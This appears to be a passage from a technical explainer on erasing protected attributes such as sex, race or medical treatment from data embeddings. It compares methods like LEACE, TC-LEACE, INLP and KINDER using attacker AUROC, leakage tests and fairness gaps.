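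To answer it, the researchers measured conditional leakage, the information about tubes that remains among patients with the same diagnosis. They trained an attacker to predict tubes from each patient's diagnosis and embedding, which came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. They then calculated the attacker's AUROC separately for patients with and without pneumothorax and averaged the two. A value of 0.5 means that the embeddings did not help the attacker. The researchers used different patients to fit the erasers, train the attackers and test the results.

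| AUROC | Original embeddings | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

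LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042. Conditional leakage was almost the same after both, so the hospital would gain almost no extra protection within diagnoses by accepting LEACE's larger loss of accuracy. LEACE does hide the link between tubes and pneumothorax better, but the diagnosis reveals that link anyway.

As the theory predicts, most of the loss came from pairs in which one image showed a tube and the other did not. These pairs accounted for 0.128 of the loss, or 73%, compared with a prediction of 0.146 from the original embeddings. Since most patients with a tube have pneumothorax, LEACE had to lower the scores of everyone with a tube. In a comparison of treated patients with those who had neither a tube nor pneumothorax, the AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For untreated patients, it fell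 only from 0.886 to 0.808. After TC-LEACE, the AUROC was 0.887 for treated patients and 0.854 for untreated ones.

The classifier did better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE even on untreated patients, who have no tube to detect. This suggests that TC-LEACE does more than let the classifier use the tube as a shortcut. Pneumothorax classifiers are known to use this shortcut, which would be useless for diagnosing new patients.

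Neither eraser gives much protection against a nonlinear attacker, since an AUROC of 0.77 is far above chance. A neural network trained to detect pneumothorax also lost little performance with either eraser. The choice between erasers therefore matters much less if the people who receive the embeddings use neural networks.

The results were similar for two other image models, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP. TC-LEACE again avoided about three quarters of LEACE's loss for linear classifiers. It increased conditional leakage by 0.025 and 0.023. These increases were detectable but within the margin of 0.0785 that the researchers had set from the noise in their test.

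### Why residualising increased the leakage

Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, proposed residualisation for chest X-ray embeddings, with age, sex and race as the protected attributes. It reduced the AUROC of a logistic regression predicting patients' sex from 0.979 to 0.507, which is close to chance. But they tested it only with linear models, which cannot detect most of what residualisation leaves behind.

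Haijun He and colleagues residualised their embeddings on the tube and attacked them with a neural network. Conditional leakage was higher than in the original embeddings.

| Image model | Original embeddings | After residualising | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 | 0.067 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.066 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 | 0.142 |

Residualising subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube from the features of every patient with a tube. Most of that difference may not be caused by the tube. Suppose pneumothorax raises one feature by 10 units and a tube raises another by 1. Since 88% of patients with a tube have pneumothorax and 11% of the others do, the first feature is 7.7 units higher on average among patients with a tube. Residualising removes the 1-unit difference caused by the tube, but it also subtracts 7.7 units from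 the first feature for every patient with a tube. Among patients with pneumothorax, those without a tube still have the full 10 units, while those with one now have only 2.3, a difference that did not exist before.

An attacker who knows the diagnosis can exploit this by looking for patients with pneumothorax whose embeddings resemble those of healthy people. The exact shift given to every patient with a tube may also leave a recognisable trace, as in the earlier home ownership example.

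### Weak associations and small groups

The evidence for TC-LEACE is weaker in the CelebA photographs. Before the main experiment, Haijun He and colleagues predicted that it would reduce the loss from pairs across groups, averaged over all 85 pairs of attributes. The loss fell by about 0.007 for all four image models, but the reductions were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (p-values of 0.056 to 0.109), so they report the hypothesis as failed. The test was also less reliable than planned, because a rule about minimum group sizes made 644 of the 1,000 resampled datasets unusable.

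The advantage of TC-LEACE over LEACE depended on the strength of the association. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, where base rates differed by 0.23 on average, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss. In the middle third, it made almost no difference. In the third with the weakest associations, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one and there is almost no loss to avoid. When base rates are nearly equal, ordinary LEACE is simpler and performs about as well.

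The advantage was large on the chest X-rays, but they provide only one pair of attributes. The researchers had also explored the X-ray data before fixing their hypotheses, whereas they set aside most of the CelebA photographs until the main test.

Equalising within each outcome also requires enough people in every combination of group and outcome. Only 170 X-rays showed a tube without pneumothorax, and about 100 of them were available for fitting each eraser, which involves estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. By the same calculation that gave an error of about 1.2 standard deviations for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, this could leave a difference of about 2.8 standard deviations on new patients. An attacker can use only part of that difference, because it has to estimate the difference from its own data. Still, among patients without pneumothorax, a linear attacker did better after TC-LEACE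 than after LEACE (0.651 compared with 0.608).

The researchers checked this explanation by fitting the erasers on the same embeddings that the hospital would release. After TC-LEACE, the linear attacker's AUROC fell to 0.502 for patients without pneumothorax and 0.483 for those with it, which is no better than chance. After LEACE, it was still 0.564 and 0.530, as the theorem implies. The difference between the two methods was also larger than in the main test when the attacker was a neural network, with a conditional AUROC of 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE. An organisation that releases a fixed, fully labelled dataset can therefore get more protection from TC-LEACE than one that applies the map to new people.

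### When to choose each target

Equalising within outcomes makes most sense when the outcome is reliable and the difference in base rates is real. If a disease is more common in one group, a diagnostic model should find more cases in that group. Equalising overall would suppress this difference and make the disease harder to detect where it is most common. Hardt and colleagues note that equalized odds allows predictions to depend on the group, but only through the outcome.

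Equalising overall is the only option when there are no outcomes to condition on, or when an organisation cleans a dataset without knowing how others will use it. Ceccon and colleagues say demographic parity is especially relevant in employment, credit and criminal justice, where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain. Official bodies also commonly use it. For example, the Dutch human rights institute's framework for assessing discrimination tests whether the people an algorithm selects for investigation are representative of the population. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry, want officials to check whether base rates differ before relying on this test, because enforcing it can give the groups unequal error rates.

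The strongest reason not to equalise within each outcome is that the outcome labels can be unjust. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women were good at their jobs, but managers gave good ratings to all 30 of those men and only 10 of the women. Suppose there are two features, a perfect test of ability and a hobby that reveals sex. Able staff are equally common among men and women, so equalising overall removes the hobby and keeps the test.

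TC-LEACE would delete both. Among staff with poor ratings, 20 of the 90 women are able and none of the 70 men are, because prejudiced managers rated some able women poorly. Scores on the ability test therefore differ between men and women with the same rating, so TC-LEACE treats the test as a proxy for sex even though it measures ability accurately.

Equalising only among people with good ratings, as in the variant of fair PCA, avoids this mistake. Everyone with a good rating is able, so among them the hobby differs between men and women but the test does not. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a related result for constraints on training. If the data wrongly record some positive cases in one group as negative, requiring equal opportunity can recover the classifier that is best for the true outcomes, provided the labels are not too noisy and the other group is large. Demographic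 parity and equalized odds do so under narrower conditions. The argument also depends on which cases are mislabelled. If managers gave good ratings only to the most exceptional women, these women would be abler than the men with good ratings, and this comparison would be misleading too.

*How to be fair?* (2024) makes the choice depend on assumptions about what a fair world would look like and how bias distorted the data. An employer who believes that ability is equally common among men and women, and that ratings understate women's ability, has a case for equalising overall or among positives. An employer who trusts the ratings should equalise within both outcomes. The paper also shows that data can sometimes count against such an assumption. It derives which datasets biased labelling could have produced from a world with equal rates of positive outcomes, and finds one example dataset that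 probably did not arise this way.

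## Testing what group information remains

An eraser guarantees only that group averages match in the data used to fit it, whether the analyst equalises them overall or within each outcome. Only an experiment can show how much a model can still learn about the group from new people's features.

### A test procedure

1. Divide the people into three parts. Fit the eraser on the first, train attackers on the erased features of the second, and score them on the third. Keep all records of one person in the same part, because an attacker might otherwise recognise the person instead of the group.
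2. Train at least one linear attacker and one non-linear attacker, such as a logistic regression and a neural network, and report the strongest result.
3. Report AUROC as well as accuracy, and state how accurate a constant guess would be.
4. Repeat the test among people with the same outcome.
5. Train the classifier that will make the decisions. Compare its approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates between groups, at the thresholds it will use.

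To test LEACE, Haijun He and colleagues ran five rounds on the CelebA photographs, each time using 58% to fit the eraser, 14% to train the attackers, 20% to score them and the rest to choose between models. The attackers are trained on people whose group is known and then used to infer the group of others. This is realistic when hospitals share embeddings, because each hospital has full records of its own patients.

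Weak attackers make an eraser look better than it is. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, used a network with five hidden layers as the attacker, trained it three times from different starting points and reported the highest accuracy. They warn that a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, a common choice in earlier work, would underestimate the leakage.

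An attacker who knows the map may also be able to undo it. Partial removal with a fixed map only shrinks the group direction, so an attacker can stretch it back, but nobody can undo a full projection. Simai and colleagues showed this problem with a map designed to match the mean and covariance of toxic and non-toxic text. A new probe recognised toxic text 87% of the time before the change, 71% afterwards, and 85% once the researchers reversed the map.

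Small samples can produce an AUROC above 0.5 by luck. An analyst can estimate how far above by shuffling the group labels among people with the same outcome in the attackers' training data and repeating the attack many times. When Haijun He and colleagues did this, the 97.5th percentile of the resulting AUROCs was about 0.02 above chance for CelebA and 0.08 above chance for the much smaller set of chest X-rays.

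Testing within outcomes separates what the features reveal from what the outcome reveals anyway. Someone who knows only the outcome can predict the group with an AUROC of

½ + |β|/2,

where β is the difference between the groups' base rates. If 75% of men and 25% of women repay their loans, this is 0.75. An attack on the erased features that scores higher shows that they reveal something extra. A lower score proves nothing, as in the chest X-ray experiment, where the overall attack on LEACE stayed below this limit although the embeddings still revealed treatment among patients with the same diagnosis. The analyst should therefore also measure conditional leakage, as in that experiment, and report the AUROC for each outcome separately, since an average can hide a large leak in one of them.

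### Why a linear probe at chance proves nothing

A common check is to train a linear probe on the erased data and confirm that it does no better than chance. If the probe uses the same data as the eraser, this result is guaranteed. With equal group means, the best logistic regression gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Haijun He and colleagues found this value for all 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, in every round and with all four image models. Checking on the same data can catch a programming error, but it provides no evidence that the erasure works on new people.

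On new data, some linear signal remains because the eraser deletes the measured difference between the groups, which is not quite the true one. Suppose the features are whitened, so that each has a variance of about 1 within the groups. Let δ be the true difference between the group means and δ + ξ the measured one, where ξ is sampling error. The projection P deletes the measured difference, so P(δ + ξ) = 0 and therefore

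Pδ = −Pξ.

All that survives of the true difference is sampling error. With n people, of whom a share q belong to group 1, each coordinate of ξ has a variance of about 1/(nq(1 − q)). Across d features, less the one direction that P deletes, the squared length of the remaining difference is about

(d − 1)/(nq(1 − q)).

The length r of the remaining difference between the groups grows with the number of features and shrinks with the number of people. It does not depend on the size of the original difference, provided that difference was large compared with the error in estimating it. If the groups are normally distributed, the best linear score reaches an AUROC of Φ(r/√2). The table gives some values for two groups of equal size.

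| Features | People used for fitting | Remaining difference (standard deviations) | Highest linear AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 768 | 2,000 | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| 768 | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 768 | 200,000 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

A real attacker usually does worse, because it has to estimate the remaining direction from its own sample. On CelebA, each eraser was fitted to about 93,000 photographs with 768 features. For data of that size, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.55 if half the people have the attribute. The linear attackers' average AUROC on new photographs was between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, so sampling error is enough to explain these scores. Sampling error is larger for rare groups. If a group makes up 1% of the data, the analyst needs about 25 times as many people to get the same precision as with two equal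 groups.

### How groups with the same average remain separable

For example, the women's data points might fill a disc of radius 1, while the men's lie on a ring of radius 3 around the same centre. Both groups have their mean at the centre, so a method that equalises means has nothing to remove. Yet four straight lines, placed 2 units above, below, left and right of the centre, form a square that contains all of the women's points and none of the men's.

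A neural network needs only four hidden units to find this square. Each unit outputs how far a point lies beyond one of the lines, or zero if the point is on the near side. The sum of the four outputs is zero for every woman and positive for every man. (The earlier example of two groups with unequal variances is the same picture in one dimension.)

The first evidence that this happens in practice came from word embeddings. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg found that new classifiers could still predict whether a word was associated with men or women after Bolukbasi and colleagues' method had removed the gender direction from the embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues then found a similar weakness in INLP, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on word embeddings from 100% to 49.3%, although a neural network still reached 85.0%.

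In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) repeated the comparison with more erasers, including two that target non-linear information. Their non-linear attacker was a kernel support vector machine.

| Eraser | Linear attacker | Non-linear attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernel version of R-LACE | 60.0% | 96.2% |
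| Gradient-based projection | 56.6% | 69.9% |

After LEACE was applied to image embeddings, neural-network attackers could still predict the group on new photographs, with an average AUROC across the 85 CelebA pairs of 0.863 to 0.903, depending on the image model. Among people with the same outcome, the attackers kept 91.5% to 97.3% of the advantage over chance they had on the original embeddings. These figures may overstate how much group information remains in an ordinary table of features, because the attributes were visible traits such as glasses or a smile, which image models represent in great detail.

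### Why a probe can remove the wrong feature

Methods such as INLP use a probe both to choose what to delete and to check the result. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argue in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that probes are unreliable for both purposes. A probe may rely on features unrelated to the group, even when the group's own feature would be enough to identify everyone's group.

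Suppose an employer scores each applicant on writing style and skill. Two women have (style, skill) scores of (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), and two men have scores of (1, 1) and (3, −1). You can tell each person's sex from style alone, since the style score is negative for women and positive for men. The skill score alone gives no information about sex, because each group has one person at −1 and one at 1.

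A support vector machine chooses the boundary that is furthest from the nearest applicants. A boundary based on style alone is 1 unit from the nearest applicants. Giving style and skill equal weight increases that distance to 1.41 units, so the classifier uses both. INLP then deletes the direction (1, 1).

| Applicant | Before | After one round of INLP | After mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
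| Second woman | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| First man | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Second man | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, −1) |

After this round, the women's average skill score is 1 and the men's is −1, so the projection has turned a harmless feature into a proxy for gender. A second round would delete everything. Iskander and colleagues cite a related warning from Kumar and colleagues that each round shortens the vectors and enough rounds reduce them to zero.

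Mean-based methods avoid this error because they don't train a probe. The difference between the group means here is (4, 0), so mean projection deletes style and leaves skill unchanged. LEACE also leaves skill unchanged. But these methods delete any average difference between the groups, whatever its cause, as they did with the payment record in the lending example.

Kumar and colleagues' argument also applies to tests. A successful attack shows that the features reveal the group, but not which feature is responsible. For example, the attacker may have detected a profession that is more common among women. Testing separately within each outcome rules out one such explanation.

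### Deleting directions in a larger space

Some erasers, such as the kernel version of fair PCA, apply a linear method to an enlarged set of non-linear features. On the dartboard, if the women are spread evenly over the bullseye, the cosine of the horizontal position averages 0.88 for the women and −0.26 for the men. Given this feature, a linear method can detect and remove the difference, although it could not detect any in the original coordinates.

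The kernel version of R-LACE solves its minimax problem in such a space. The kernel determines which non-linear features the space contains, and an attacker can use other features. This explains why the method hardly hindered the non-linear attacker in the table. Iskander and colleagues note that its protection can fail even against an attacker who uses the same kernel with different settings.

Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, compute the larger set of features explicitly. Each new feature is the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the old features plus a random shift.

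1. Calculate the average of the new features for each group.
2. Find the directions along which these averages differ, and delete them with an orthogonal projection.
3. In the higher-order versions, also delete directions along which the groups' covariances or third moments (averages of products of three deviations) differ.

The analyst can apply the map to new people without knowing their groups, or insert it in the middle of a network during training. The map outputs new features, so any layers or classifier that follow must be trained on them.

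The method guarantees only that the groups match on the chosen statistics after the projection, provided the averages are exact for the whole population. The features are fully independent of the group only if those statistics determine the distributions. The method resembles the variant of fair PCA that brings covariances closer together, but goes further. A separate theorem gives full independence when each group's features are a linear transformation, plus a shift, of variables with the same distribution in every group. The projection then has to delete every direction in which the transformations differ, which leaves nothing if one group varies twice as much as the other in every direction.

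Mogharabin and colleagues measured only partial removal on embeddings of tweets, with the author's dialect as the protected attribute. They used HSIC, a measure of dependence that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when two quantities are independent. The first-order version reduced HSIC by 2.5% and the third-order version by 57%. In theory, the first-order version should close the gap between the group averages, but the measured gap barely changed, so it may have estimated the direction poorly.

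The effects on decisions were more encouraging. On the same tweets, the largest gap between dialects in true positive rate fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 80.1% to 79.2%. With LEACE, the gap was 26.3 points.

### Moving people to the boundary

Gradient-based projection, the method of Iskander and colleagues, replaces INLP's linear classifier with a small neural network. Let f(x) be the network's score, which is zero where it considers both groups equally likely. The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The method moves each person to

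x′ = x − f(x) ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²,

then trains a new network on the result and repeats. If the score is linear, this formula is exactly one round of INLP.

One step is not enough when the boundary is curved. Suppose the score on the dartboard is the squared distance from the centre minus 4, so the boundary is at distance 2. A man at distance 3 moves to 2.17, close to the boundary. A woman at distance 1, the edge of the bullseye, overshoots to 2.5. The men are now closer to the centre than the women, so a new network can separate the two groups again.

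For classifiers predicting professions from BERT embeddings of the biographies, gradient-based projection reduced the combined true positive rate gap from 0.156 to 0.099 and lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 78.8%. INLP reduced the gap only to 0.135 and lowered accuracy to 75.7%. A neural-network attacker recognised gender 99.3% of the time before the removal, 95.8% after INLP and 69.7% after gradient-based projection.

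That is a large improvement, but the accuracy is still well above the 54% from a constant guess. The method also offers no guarantee against a stronger attacker. It depends on how well each network learns to detect the group, so it may do little with small datasets. The organisation also has to keep all the networks and run each new person's features through them in order.

### Learning a new representation

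Simai and colleagues train an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks that compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder turns each embedding into a code of 512 numbers. The decoder receives the code and the person's group, and has to rebuild the original embedding. The training loss is

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(code, group).

Because the decoder gets the group separately, the code can leave it out without making the reconstruction worse. After training, the organisation uses only the encoder, which does not need anyone's group.

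The theory assumes that the group and some other content determine each embedding, that both can be recovered from the embedding, and that the content is independent of the group. Under these assumptions, if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is exactly independent of the group, the code keeps all the other content and no attacker can predict the group from the code better than chance. Training on a finite sample may not reach this ideal solution.

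The assumption that content is independent of the group fails whenever the groups' base rates differ. Simai and colleagues simulated this by making one of three hidden variables depend increasingly on the group. Attackers still predicted the group no better than chance, but the code lost more and more of that variable. Even a perfect code would contain group information among cases with the same outcome if it helped to predict the outcome, for the reason given in the previous section.

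The autoencoder gave the strongest results of the methods described here. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, at the recommended setting, an attacker recognised gender 54.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for a constant guess. Three other kinds of attacker reached 54.3% to 56.8%. Profession accuracy was 72.3%, down from about 80.5% on the original embeddings. When gender accuracy was about 56%, profession accuracy was 74% with the autoencoder, compared with 56% and 61% with the two versions of Obliviator, a leading rival method.

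The researchers trained each configuration with five random seeds and reported the one with the best trade-off, so the figures somewhat overstate typical performance. A direct statistical test also still detected dependence in two tweet datasets. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never rejected independence, but with samples of 5,000 it did so in 13 of 20 samples for one dataset and 10 of 20 for the other. Chance alone would produce about one rejection in 20.

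### Several attributes at once

Linear erasers can easily hide several attributes. The analyst can put all the group columns into one cross-covariance matrix and delete every direction together, or remove the attributes one at a time. Any order works, because once the features have zero covariance with sex, for example, any further linear map leaves that covariance at zero.

A non-linear step can expose group information that an earlier step hid from linear classifiers. In the earlier example of home and car ownership, a step meant to hide age could output the product of the two columns, and linear classifiers could then predict sex again. The analyst should therefore test every attribute and their combinations after the last step.

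Mogharabin and colleagues removed gender, race and age together from US hospital records and predicted which intensive-care patients would die. Each gap below is the average, in percentage points, of four differences between groups, including those in positive predictions and true positive rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Gender gap | Race gap | Age gap | Gap across combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
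| No removal | 91.9% | 2.1 | 23.2 | 2.5 | 46.6 |
| LEACE, linear classifier | 78.3% | 2.3 | 21.4 | 6.2 | 54.4 |
| KINDER, linear classifier | 80.6% | 1.2 | 22.5 | 7.1 | 46.6 |
| KINDER, trained with the network | 92.0% | 0.7 | 15.4 | 3.3 | 44.8 |

Most of KINDER's advantage came from training the whole network around it. When both methods used the same kind of classifier, KINDER beat LEACE for gender and combinations but did slightly worse for race and age. Accuracy is a poor measure here because predicting that everyone survives would be right 90% of the time.

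No method did much to reduce the gaps between combinations of race, gender and age, some of which contain very few people. The smallest racial group made up 0.2% of the records, even before it was divided by gender and age. In a second task, predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care, KINDER slightly reduced the average error but raised the error for the worst-served combination from 5.55 to 7.01 days.

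### When the leakage matters

If an organisation keeps its data private and uses a linear classifier, the information that a neural network could recover is mostly inaccessible. The classifier gives all groups the same average score, apart from sampling error. Decisions can still be unequal at a threshold or in a choice among many classes, but the last step of the test measures these inequalities directly. Removing more information would lower accuracy considerably. On the biographies, LEACE reduced accuracy by about 1 percentage point with a retrained classifier, while the autoencoder reduced it by about 8, although the two experiments used different classifiers.

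Leakage is also an imperfect guide to unfair decisions. With embeddings from RoBERTa, another language model, an attacker recognised gender 81% of the time after INLP and 66% after gradient-based projection. The true positive rate gaps were nevertheless similar (0.107 and 0.095). On tweets, leakage was almost the same after INLP and R-LACE (62%), but the gaps were 0.18 and 0.14. Leakage and gaps can differ because a model trained to predict an outcome uses group information only where it helps that prediction, while an attacker is trained only to recover the group.

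Remaining group information is a much greater concern if the later model is non-linear and the labels may be biased. If the labels are biased, group information helps predict them, and a neural network or random forest can use it even when the features pass every linear test. Anyone planning to use such a model should either choose a non-linear erasure method or show, with the actual model, that decisions do not differ more between groups than the outcomes justify.

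If the organisation shares the data, it can't control or test the models that others later train on it. An AUROC near 0.9 means that a recipient with some labelled examples can infer the group of most other people, so nobody should describe linearly erased data as anonymous. For embeddings shared for a specific task, Haijun He and colleagues recommend either a non-linear eraser that works within each outcome or safeguards outside the data, such as restricted access and data-use agreements. They do not provide such an eraser.
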